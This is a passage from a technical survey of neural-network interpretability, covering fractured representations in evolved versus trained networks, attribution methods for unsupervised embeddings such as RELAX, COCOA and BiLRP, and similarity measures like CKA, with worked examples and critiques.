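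Left-right symmetry appears early in the evolved network and persists. The network has only 24 distinct activation patterns, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network has many more patterns, many of them fine-grained and unlike any part of a skull, and it shows no symmetry until the output. Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network builds the two sides separately instead of reusing one computation, and entangled because unrelated parts of the picture share computation. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

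In the evolved network that draws a skull, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes an eye wink. In an evolved network that draws an apple, a single weight swings the stem. Changing single weights in the trained networks distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

The trained network might look disordered only because of the choice of axes, which can also lower a disentanglement score. To test this, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its principal components, which made the trained network look only slightly more orderly. They also changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't favour any choice of axes, and found the same contrast. Networks with standard ReLU units were fractured as well.

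The experiment proves that a network can be right on every possible input and still have disorderly internals. It is weaker evidence that gradient descent causes the disorder, because the comparison favours the evolved networks in two ways. Each target picture was one that an evolved network had already found, so it suited that network's structure. Picbreeder's visitors also chose among pictures made by small random changes to a network's weights and connections. If such changes ruined a network's picture, that network was less likely to have descendants, so the visitors indirectly selected for the property that the weight test measures. The other networks' training did not reward this property. This fits the result of Braun, Grant and Saxe, in which robustness to weight changes is what constrains a representation.

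Kumar and colleagues stress the route by which the picture was found. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything resembling a skull did, and later generations built on that symmetry. In older experiments they cite, the same evolutionary algorithm had to reach a fixed target picture without human choices, and it produced much more bloated networks.

The later paper *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient descent can do better on such pictures. Its method repeatedly removes units that duplicate others in the same layer and retrains the rest. In one network this cut 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. The method worked only near a particular depth, which differed from picture to picture, and three standard pruning methods failed at the same size. The paper scores a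 network by the share of its weights that can be changed slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the object, so weights with hardly any effect also raise the score.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), who include two of the original authors, added a penalty for activations that a small autoencoder can't compress. With some random seeds, but not all, the resulting networks drew a butterfly using much more symmetrical units. To test whether regularity is useful beyond appearance, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. Such a network first memorises its training examples and only much later solves new ones. The best version of the penalty cut the median time to solve new examples from 98,000 training steps to 8,000.

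Part of the speed-up on this task comes merely from pushing activations into fewer dimensions. In one set-up, an autoencoder with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about regularity, still cut the time to 33,000 steps, compared with 13,000 for the trained version. A compressible representation also need not be well factored. Kumar and colleagues note that the shortest description of a skull might have no separate control for the jaw.

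### Evidence from larger models

The original evidence about language models is anecdotal. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three tries, but got the same sum wrong three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025 GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. Such failures suggest that a model has separate procedures for what should be one skill, but they could have other causes. Correct output is also weak evidence of a good representation, since the trained skull network made no visible errors.

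Internal measurements are more informative. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 image models on ten changes, such as from two to three or from clean to dirty. For the change from two to three, they used images of handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each kind, they paired each image of two with a similar image of three and averaged the differences between their embeddings to get a direction. They then checked whether this direction matched the differences in other pairs better than those in random pairs.

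| Change | Same kind of image: tests passed (%) | Different kinds: tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Young to old | 100.0 | 94.6 |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5 | 51.8 |
| Two to three | 100.0 | 46.9 |
| Dry to wet | 97.8 | 18.3 |
| All ten changes | 99.1 | 52.2 |

Many models thus seem to learn "three" separately for each kind of image, which is what "fractured" would mean here. In a model trained on labelled photographs, the direction failed to carry over in 8 of 12 combinations. In a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, it carried over in all 12. This may be because captions use the same word for three fingers and three dots.

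Passing the test shows only that a match is better than chance, and many of the matches between different kinds of image were weak. Some failures may be due to small samples, because several of the changes had only 30 images per combination. The models with the most consistent directions within one kind of image also tended to share those directions across kinds, so the fragmentation is not inherent to image models.

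*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports a similar trend in language models. In the Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models kept information about neighbouring words more disentangled. This finding concerns two- and three-word sequences, which are very different from skills such as counting.

In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) argues that fragmentation is the default because there are many ways to fit the data, training usually finds a patchwork first, and there is little pressure to unify it once the predictions are good enough. Networks trained on the division task follow this order, memorising first and finding a general solution later. Shai and colleagues' transformers did the reverse, starting with separate factors and losing them only when the data required it. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the amount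 of data on a topic may determine which happens, so a language model could represent common topics well and rare ones as a patchwork. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing a large language model's representations of the same skill on common and rare topics.

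## How can an embedding be explained without a task?

An attribution map explains a single number, such as the probability of "pomeranian" in Zeiler and Fergus's experiment. An encoder trained on unlabelled images produces only a vector, such as the 512 values of a ResNet18 embedding, and nobody has assigned a meaning to any of these values. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) describes research on the backbone, the part of an image model that produces this vector, as still in its early stages.

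To draw a map, researchers first have to reduce the vector to a single number. They can take one component at a time, compare the vector with that of an altered copy of the image, or compare it with the vector of a different image. The choice affects the map because a region can be important for one of these numbers and irrelevant to another.

### One map for each component

Bertolini and colleagues treat every component of the embedding as a separate output. Their method has four steps:

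1. Choose a layer. The activations of a convolutional layer form a grid of positions, with many channels at each position.
2. For each component $\Psi_i$ of the embedding, compute the gradient with respect to these activations.
3. Combine the gradients across channels, which leaves one map per component.
4. Combine the component maps into a single map and enlarge it to the size of the image.

They also try two variants of the second step. One multiplies each gradient by the activation, and the other, Grad-CAM, weights whole channels by their gradients.

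The result depends heavily on the rule for combining maps. Suppose an embedding has four components, and these are their gradients at two positions:

| Gradients | Mean | Mean absolute value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

(The variance here divides the sum of squared deviations by 3, one less than the number of components.) The mean is zero at the first position because the two effects cancel. The absolute value avoids cancellation, but it is zero only where every gradient is zero, so most of the map is highlighted. Bertolini and colleagues propose the variance because it gives sparser maps. They recommend using the absolute value for channels and the variance for components, or the reverse, to see what dominates an embedding. Using the absolute value for both helps find what the embedding leaves out.

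The variance can also miss a position that the embedding depends on. If all four gradients at a position were 1, their variance would be 0, although every component depends on that position. The variance can also rank positions differently from a later task. If the task's output is a weighted sum of the components, $\sum_i w_i \Psi_i$, its gradient at a position is the same weighted sum of the component gradients. With weights (−1, 1, 0, 0), the task has a gradient of 2 at the first position and 0 at the second. With weights (1, 1, 0, 0), the gradient is 0 at the first position and 2 at the second. For random, independent weights with mean 0 and equal variance, the expected squared gradient is proportional to the sum of the squared component gradients, which is 2 at the first position and 3 at the second. A typical linear task therefore depends more on the second position, which the variance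 rule ranks lower.

### Does the map depend on the network?

An edge detector can outline the bird in a photograph without using the network, so a saliency map that outlines the bird doesn't necessarily show what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time while the others stay trained. The second trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. In both cases, a map that explains what the network learned should change.

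Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. When the gradient was multiplied by the input, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, because the multiplication puts the picture back into the map. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, and a viewer could easily miss this change.

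*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the images. It used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object and passed. Failing the test on ordinary photographs is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing is also weak evidence in a method's favor, because a meaningless pattern computed from the weights would change when the weights do.

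### The noise score

Bertolini and colleagues turn a similar comparison into a measure of the embedding itself. They reason that an informative embedding should depend on a real image in a different way from an image of random pixels. With $A(x)$ as the combined map for an image $x$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their noise score is

$$N = \operatorname{average}_{\text{positions}}\, |A(x) - A(x_{\text{noise}})|.$$

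For example, if a map with four positions is (1, 0.2, 0, 0) for a photograph and (0.6, 1, 0, 0.4) for noise, the differences are 0.4, 0.8, 0 and 0.4, and the score is 0.4. The score between two noise images serves as a reference.

On ResNet18, how well the score worked depended on the type of map. With plain gradients, it separated a trained network from an untrained one at every depth. With activations multiplied by gradients, it failed in the early layers, which fits what Adebayo and colleagues found when they multiplied by the input. With Grad-CAM, it worked only in the deepest layers.

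Bertolini and colleagues tested whether the score tracks informativeness by randomising single layers of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and comparing each network's average noise score with its accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.91 for top-1 accuracy (the correct class comes first) and 0.89 for top-5 accuracy (the correct class is among the first five).

These correlations come from twelve versions of one network, most of which no longer worked. The intact network had a top-1 accuracy of 74.2%, and randomising layer 12, 17 or 14 reduced it to 63.7%, 30.0% or 4.3% respectively. The other eight versions were at or below 1.8%. The experiment mainly shows that the score can distinguish a working network from a broken one, but people choosing an encoder usually compare several that work. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of the information in the features, because the final classifier kept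 its trained weights. It could fail on features in a form it wasn't trained on, even if a newly trained probe could still use them.

In another experiment, Bertolini and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to MNIST images of handwritten digits. The relative drop in an autoencoder's noise score had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the amount of noise. They suggest using the score to detect data that differ from the training set. But the score measures how far an image's map is from the map of a noise image, so it should fall as the image becomes noisier. A harder test would use clean images of a new kind, such as letters.

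### The variance score

The second measure concerns what Bertolini and colleagues call conciseness. They expect separate components of a disentangled embedding to depend on separate parts of the image, at least most of the time. The variance score takes the components' maps before they are combined, computes the variance across components at each position, and averages over positions:

$$V = \operatorname{average}_{\text{positions}}\, \operatorname{Var}_i\big(A_i(x)\big).$$

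The variance of values between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1/4. It reaches that limit when half of the values are 0 and half are 1.

This limit fits poorly with the aim, because the score is highest when maps overlap in a varied way, not when they are separate. Suppose an embedding has ten components, and each depends on its own tenth of the image, with no overlap. At every position one map is 1 and nine are 0, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With 512 components that divide the image in the same way, it is about 0.002. But if every component's map covers a random half of the image, the score is close to 0.25, even though any two maps share about a quarter of the image.

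This may be why untrained networks score so high. Untrained versions of ResNet18 and Inception V3 scored close to the maximum, as did the trained versions, so a high score is not evidence that training separated anything. Trained AlexNet scored far below its untrained version. Bertolini and colleagues attribute the drop to redundancy in its embedding, which has 9,216 components, compared with 512 for ResNet18 and 2,048 for Inception V3. That is plausible, but the three networks also differ in architecture, so comparing them can't establish that size is the cause.

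In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) tested the underlying expectation more directly. They trained 120 variational autoencoders on each of two datasets, varying β, the setting that encourages disentanglement, and measured how similar the attribution maps of different units were. A higher β went with slightly less similar maps on MNIST (a rank correlation of −0.15) but more similar maps on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes (0.43).

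Crabbé and van der Schaar use the position and size of a shape to explain this. These are separate factors, but a network can compute both from the shape's edges, so two well-separated units may depend on the same pixels. Differences between maps are therefore a doubtful measure of disentanglement, however one computes them.

### Training with the scores

Bertolini and colleagues also used both scores during training. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST together with a linear classifier that read its embedding, and minimised

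$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} - \lambda_1 N - \lambda_2 V.$$

They tried seven combinations of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ with embeddings of four sizes. Some of the test accuracies, in per cent and averaged over four runs, were:

| Scores used | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 ± 0.7 | 93.7 ± 0.3 | 97.2 ± 0.2 | 97.7 ± 0.2 |
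| Noise, λ₁ = 0.1 | 87.8 ± 0.0 | 94.3 ± 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 97.8 ± 0.3 |
| Noise, λ₁ = 1 | 89.3 ± 0.5 | 95.1 ± 0.5 | 97.3 ± 0.1 | 97.9 ± 0.1 |
| Variance, λ₂ = 0.01 | 88.6 ± 0.9 | 94.8 ± 0.8 | 97.6 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.2 |
| Both, λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1 | 88.5 ± 2.1 | 94.6 ± 0.8 | 97.4 ± 0.2 | 97.8 ± 0.2 |

The gain is clearest for the three-dimensional embedding, where all seven settings beat the baseline and the best raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.1%. At the other sizes, many of the gains are within the error, and with two and five dimensions the noise score with λ₁ = 0.1 gave slightly lower accuracy than no score. Picking the best of seven settings by test accuracy also makes the gain look larger than it would be on new data.

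Computing the scores is slow because it requires a backward pass for every component. With three dimensions, the noise score increased the time per epoch (one pass through the training data) from 12 to 225 seconds, even though the experimenters applied the scores only once every 20 batches. With ten dimensions, an epoch with the noise score took 1,569 seconds. The variance score was much faster, at 18–22 seconds per epoch. All models of a given size trained for the same number of epochs, which was 15 for three dimensions. In the time that the model with the noise score needed for those 15 epochs, the ordinary model could have trained for about 280. It is unclear whether the score leads to a better embedding or only to faster progress per epoch, because the models were not compared at equal training time.

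### Comparing an image with altered copies of itself

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, avoid separate maps for the components by hiding parts of the image and checking how far the whole embedding moves. If $h$ is the embedding of the full image and $\bar h$ that of a masked copy, the importance of pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$R_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_M\left[\cos(h, \bar h)\, M_{ij}\right].$$

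The mask $M$ is 1 at visible pixels, 0 at hidden ones, and in between near the edges of hidden areas. A pixel scores high if the embedding tends to stay similar when that pixel is visible.

For example, suppose an image has three regions with brightness $a = b = c = 1$, and an encoder produces the embedding $(2a, b)$, which doesn't depend on $c$. Each mask hides each region with probability one half. The cosine similarity is 1 with both $a$ and $b$ visible, 0.89 with only $a$, and 0.45 with only $b$, and we count it as 0 with neither. The scores are 0.47 for $a$, 0.36 for $b$ and 0.29 for $c$. Since $c$ scores above 0 without affecting the embedding, only the differences between scores are meaningful.

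Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks per image. They report that this keeps the error of each score below 0.01 with 99% probability, but their formula gives 0.03, and an error of 0.01 would take about 26,500 masks. They also measure the uncertainty of each pixel by how much the similarity varies, and can remove uncertain pixels from the map. *REPEAT* (2024) instead gives each pixel a probability of being important, and reports uncertainty estimates that are better at detecting unfamiliar data.

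SimCLR is an encoder trained to give altered versions of the same photograph similar embeddings. When this encoder was tested on one dataset, the highest-scoring pixel lay on a labelled object in 68.7% of images, compared with 59.9% for plain gradients. In a study with 13 people and 10 images, participants chose RELAX's map 79 times out of 130, the version without uncertain pixels 29 times, and the three gradient methods 21 times in total.

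The comparison leaves out the stronger ways of combining gradients. All three gradient methods used the mean rule, which averages the signed gradients of the components, so effects can cancel. Measuring whether the map falls on objects also assumes that the encoder uses the objects. If an encoder relies on the background, a faithful map would score badly, and people might not choose it either. RELAX also did better on Wickstrøm and colleagues' remaining test, which is based on how a separate classifier responds, but that test directly measures what matters to the classifier, not to the encoder.

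Crabbé and van der Schaar use the inner product in place of the cosine similarity. For the image $x$ under study, they define a function of any other image $\tilde x$,

$$g_x(\tilde x) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde x)\rangle = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde x),$$

and pass it to an ordinary attribution method as if it were a class score. In the example, $g_x = 2 \times 2a + 1 \times b = 4a + b$. Multiplying gradients by inputs gives 4 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The scores add up to 5, which is the squared length of the embedding, and the ignored region gets nothing.

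This function also does not depend on the embedding's axes. Rotating the embedding space leaves every inner product unchanged but changes the absolute value and variance of the component gradients. This independence is an advantage for embeddings whose coordinates have no special meaning. However, large components dominate the function. A component that is always close to 100 gets a weight of about 100, even if it hardly varies between images.

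In tests on images and heart recordings, hiding the highest-scoring parts moved the embedding much further than hiding random parts. Crabbé and van der Schaar then compared four encoders for MNIST, trained to reconstruct images, remove noise, fill in missing parts or classify digits. The correlations between the encoders' score maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. The researchers conclude that different training tasks produce representations that are not interchangeable. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with the task, so comparing two encoders trained on the same task from different random seeds would also be useful.

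*Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), a study of sparse image embeddings, still uses a form of this method. It draws maps from the gradient of the embedding's squared length, which is twice the gradient of $g_x$ at $x$. For a photograph of a cat and a laptop, the sparsest model's map mostly highlighted the background. The same model tended to retrieve laptop pictures as the closest matches, which supports the map. When the researchers cropped out the laptop, the map concentrated on the cat.

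### Similar to what, and compared with what?

Comparing an image only with itself limits the questions one can ask. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user choose a set of images of interest, the corpus $C$, and a set to contrast them with, the foil $F$. The number to explain is the difference in average similarity,

$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x^c \in C} \cos\big(f(x), f(x^c)\big) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x^v \in F} \cos\big(f(x), f(x^v)\big).$$

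In the three-region example, let the corpus embedding point along (0, 1) and the foil embedding along (1, 0). The full image, with embedding (2, 1), has $\gamma = -0.45$. Hiding $a$ raises $\gamma$ to 1, and hiding $b$ lowers it to −1. Region $a$ was the most important for the embedding as a whole, but it makes the image less like the corpus.

Lin and colleagues tested the method, which they call COCOA, on X-rays of bones, labelled normal or abnormal. They blurred pixels in order of importance and recorded the probability that a classifier gave to the corpus's class, averaged over the process. A lower value means that the map found the pixels supporting that class. Using the same masking procedure for both methods, they found:

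| Map | X-ray from the same class as the corpus | X-ray from the other class |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| RELAX | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| COCOA | 0.42 | 0.18 |

RELAX does slightly worse than random on X-rays from the other class, though not because of a fault in the method. It highlights whatever the embedding depends on, including signs of the X-ray's own class, and blurring those signs makes the corpus's class more likely. COCOA did best in nearly all such comparisons across three datasets. Even a corpus of one image could work well.

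Since CLIP matches images with captions, its corpus can be a caption. When the corpus was "This is a photo of a bee" and the foil was "flower", the map highlighted the bee. Lin and colleagues warn that the method cannot explain similarity to a corpus if the model has learned nothing about that corpus. The formula still gives a number, so a user could get a meaningless map without realising it.

A suitable foil may not exist. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) explains location encoders, which turn coordinates into vectors that match images of the place. Its mapping method subtracts the effect of a neutral input, such as an empty string for language. Coordinates have no neutral input because every pair is a real place, so the study uses the north pole, where most training sets have little or no data.

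*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) compares an image with a single reference, which may be another image or a caption. Meijer and Bos first tried weighting each mask by the distance between the masked image and the reference, as RELAX does with similarity, but the distances often differed by less than 0.0001. They therefore rank the masks, keep the 10% that bring the image closest to the reference and the 10% that take it furthest away, and subtract one group from the other. When they compared a bee with a fly, the wings brought the images closer together and the stripes moved them further apart.

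The maps can depend on how much of the picture the masks leave visible. For a photograph of a car and the caption "a bicycle", the map highlighted the wheels when the masks left 1–10% of the picture visible, and the car's body when they left 20–90% visible. Meijer and Bos suggest that wheels on their own may look like parts of a bicycle. Both maps may be right about the masked images that the network received, but the embedding that needs explaining comes from the full photograph.

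Meijer and Bos also applied Adebayo and colleagues' weight randomisation test. Randomising layers one after another quickly destroyed the map. When they randomised only one layer at a time, the correlation with the original map ranged from 0.10 to 0.92, depending on the layer. The map therefore hardly depended on what the layer with the 0.92 correlation had learned. These figures come from a single pair of images.

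### Which parts match which?

Separate maps for two images can't show which parts of them correspond. Suppose one component of an embedding counts eyes and another counts wheels, wherever they appear. One picture has an eye on the left and a wheel on the right, and the other has them swapped. The inner product of the embeddings is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Separate maps would highlight all four objects without showing that the similarity comes from matching eye with eye and wheel with wheel.

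Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, divide the similarity among such pairs. For a linear encoder $f(x) = Wx$, the division is exact:

$$\langle Wx, Wx' \rangle = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_{:,i}, W_{:,i'} \rangle\, x_i\, x'_{i'}.$$

Each term belongs to one part $i$ of the first input and one part $i'$ of the second. For deep networks, Eberle and colleagues build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output value back through the network and divides it at each unit in proportion to what the unit's inputs contributed. Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP for every component $m$ of both embeddings and multiplies the results:

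$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_m \mathrm{LRP}(f_m, x) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(f_m, x').$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every score in the first input by every score in the second. In networks with ReLU units and no constant terms, the pair scores add up to the similarity. Because the amount of computation grows with the number of components, Eberle and colleagues first use a random projection to reduce large embeddings to 100 dimensions.

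One test of BiLRP used a network trained to count the matching digits in two sequences of six, so the correct pairs were known. BiLRP's scores were closer to the correct answer than those of three simpler methods. On VGG-16, an image classifier, BiLRP matched birds' eyes with each other, but also a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. For two pictures of large animals, most of the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of one picture.

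When Eberle and colleagues compared photographs of faces, the maps showed that similarity in VGG-16's last feature layer depended on a few details such as the eyes or nose, while similarity in a middle layer depended on much more of the face. This led them to suspect that the last layer had lost information needed to identify people. Classifiers trained to recognise 605 people confirmed this, with an accuracy of 62% using the middle layer and 19% using the last one.

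Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, reports its use on text encoders, and *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) links parts of captions with parts of images. *HiLRP* (2026) adapts LRP to vision transformers and identifies which pixels make an encoder treat a photograph and its mirror image as similar. It explains the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, but the pixel scores would add up to zero because scaling up an embedding doesn't change that similarity. *HiLRP* avoids this by treating the embeddings' lengths as constants during the backward pass.

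Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) provide the most practical evidence for these methods in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They used PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two sources. A classifier trained on its embeddings reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. For pairs of X-rays from COVID patients, BiLRP showed that the similarity between their embeddings came from text printed on both images.

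Kauffmann and colleagues found similar shortcuts in general image encoders. CLIP matched garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the photographs, while SimCLR and another encoder, Barlow Twins, matched photographs of fish by the people in them. They then checked whether these shortcuts affected later tasks. Putting the logo on every photograph reduced the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Keeping only fish photographs with people in them, and rebalancing the classes, reduced accuracy from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. A supervised network was generally more stable.

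The COVID classifier's overall accuracy did not show a large difference between the two sources. The classifier was correct on every X-ray from one source, but on the other it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID. Finding this difference through accuracy required labels and a record of each X-ray's source, whereas BiLRP had identified the printed text using only the encoder and pairs of images.

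## Do two networks represent things in the same way?

BiLRP explains why one encoder gives two photographs similar embeddings. Comparing two encoders is harder because an activation in one has no obvious counterpart in the other. Researchers need these comparisons to judge whether a finding about one network is likely to hold for another and to see what fine-tuning has changed inside a model.

### Why neurons don't match one to one

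If we train the same architecture twice on the same data from different random seeds, the neurons usually end up in a different order. Swapping two neurons along with their weights has no effect on the output, so training has no reason to prefer one order. We could search for the best pairing, but the two networks may also divide the same information among their neurons in different ways. Here are three made-up networks with two neurons each:

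| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) | (1, 2) |
| Dog | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Car | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| Truck | (−2, −1) | (−0.4, −2.2) | (−1, −2) |

Network A's first neuron separates animals from vehicles, and its second separates small things from large ones. Network B's representation is A's rotated by 53 degrees. The distances between inputs are the same in both networks, and a linear probe can read the same properties from either. But both of B's neurons correlate most strongly with A's first neuron (0.83 and 0.94), so neither is a good match for A's second.

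Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a comparison of two networks' representations should ignore the order of the neurons, rotations of the whole activation space, and scaling of all activations by the same factor.

Network C has A's two properties on the same neurons, but with the first at half the strength and the second at double. The next layer could compensate by adjusting its weights, as it could for any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons why a similarity measure should still not ignore all such maps. First, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, a linear map can generally turn its activations on those inputs into any others, so a measure that ignored these maps would give all such layers the same score. Second, training is sensitive to scale. Gradient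 descent learns first along the directions with the most variance, and networks trained from different seeds tend to have similar high-variance directions. On this view, A and C are different, although they contain the same information.

### RSA, SVCCA and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares two networks without matching their neurons. It measures the distance between each pair of inputs in one network, does the same in the other, and correlates the two lists of distances. In A, the cat is 2 away from the dog and 4 away from the car. B has the same distances, but in C these two distances are swapped. With a rank correlation, RSA gives 1 for A and B and 0.5 for A and C. With an ordinary correlation, the second score would be −0.16, so RSA scores depend heavily on choices like this one.

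Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, works with directions instead of distances:

1. In each network, keep the directions of highest variance until they account for a set share of the total, such as 99%.
2. Find the direction in one network and the direction in the other whose values correlate most strongly across the inputs.
3. Repeat with directions uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and average the correlations.

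The second and third steps are ordinary canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Stretching a direction doesn't change its correlations, so SVCCA gives a perfect score of 1 to both pairs.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products between inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

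where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For networks A and B,

$$A^{\top}A = \begin{pmatrix}16 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^{\top}A = \begin{pmatrix}9.6 & -3.2\\ 12.8 & 2.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries add up to 272 in both matrices, and also in $B^{\top}B$, because rotation leaves this sum unchanged. CKA is therefore $272/(\sqrt{272}\,\sqrt{272}) = 1$. For A and C, $C^{\top}A$ has 8 in both diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere, so CKA is $128/272 = 0.47$.

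| Pair | RSA (rank correlation) | SVCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (rotated) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C (stretched unevenly) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 |

### Can a measure find the matching layer?

Kornblith and colleagues tested these measures on networks where they could reasonably assume the right answer. They trained ten copies of a convolutional network from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer in one copy, the most similar layer in another copy should be the one in the same position. The measures picked that layer in the following share of cases:

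| Measure | Correct layer (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, two versions | 1.4 and 10.6 |
| SVCCA, two versions | 9.9 and 15.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |

Guessing would give roughly 10%. The gap was much smaller on transformers, where every measure did better than chance.

CKA does well here because it weights each direction by its variance. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the principal components of the two networks, as unit vectors over the inputs, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are proportional to their variances, then

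$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

CCA gives every direction equal weight, including the many small ones that differ from seed to seed. In the same paper, CKA also revealed redundant layers. In a network with eight times the usual number of layers, more than half were very similar to the last one, and probes confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

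### Moving CKA without changing the network's behaviour

High-variance directions aren't always the ones that affect the network's output. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, continued training a CIFAR-10 network to preserve its outputs while moving the CKA scores between its layers toward values they chose. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike by CKA, 85.4% after they made them look as different as possible, and 85.5% after they made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree.

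The retrained network had moved some of the activations for one class far away from the rest. Davari and colleagues show mathematically why this lowers CKA. If the activation for a single typical input among $n$ moves very far away, CKA between the old and new activations falls to about $\sqrt{D}/n$, where $D$ is the effective number of dimensions. For 10,000 inputs and ten effective dimensions, that is about 0.0003, even though the other 9,999 activations have not moved. In another experiment, they moved the activations for a whole class without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, but a single linear classifier was over 90% accurate on both the original and the moved activations.

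Less deliberate changes have the same effect. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the output unchanged. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that such rescaling can bring CKA arbitrarily close to 0. Suppose two networks represent the same two features, which are independent and equally strong. Multiplying the variance of the first feature by $M$ in one network and the variance of the second by $M$ in the other gives a CKA of $2M/(M^2+1)$. Networks A and C are the case $M=4$. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that noise a network ignores can also hide a match.

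CKA can also be too high. With many neurons and few inputs, it approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) removes this bias with a corrected formula. Davari and colleagues compared a properly trained network, one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was high, although their filters looked completely different. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025), one way of combining tokens gave very high CKA between the representations of English sentences and their Italian translations in the first layers of DeepSeek-V3, while two other measures indicated little similarity in those layers.

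### Does any measure win throughout?

To choose between measures, researchers need pairs of networks whose similarity they know from other evidence. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses differences in what the networks can do as that evidence. A good measure should show large differences between representations when, for example, probes on them differ greatly in accuracy. CKA failed one such check, because removing low-variance principal components clearly reduced probe accuracy but hardly changed CKA.

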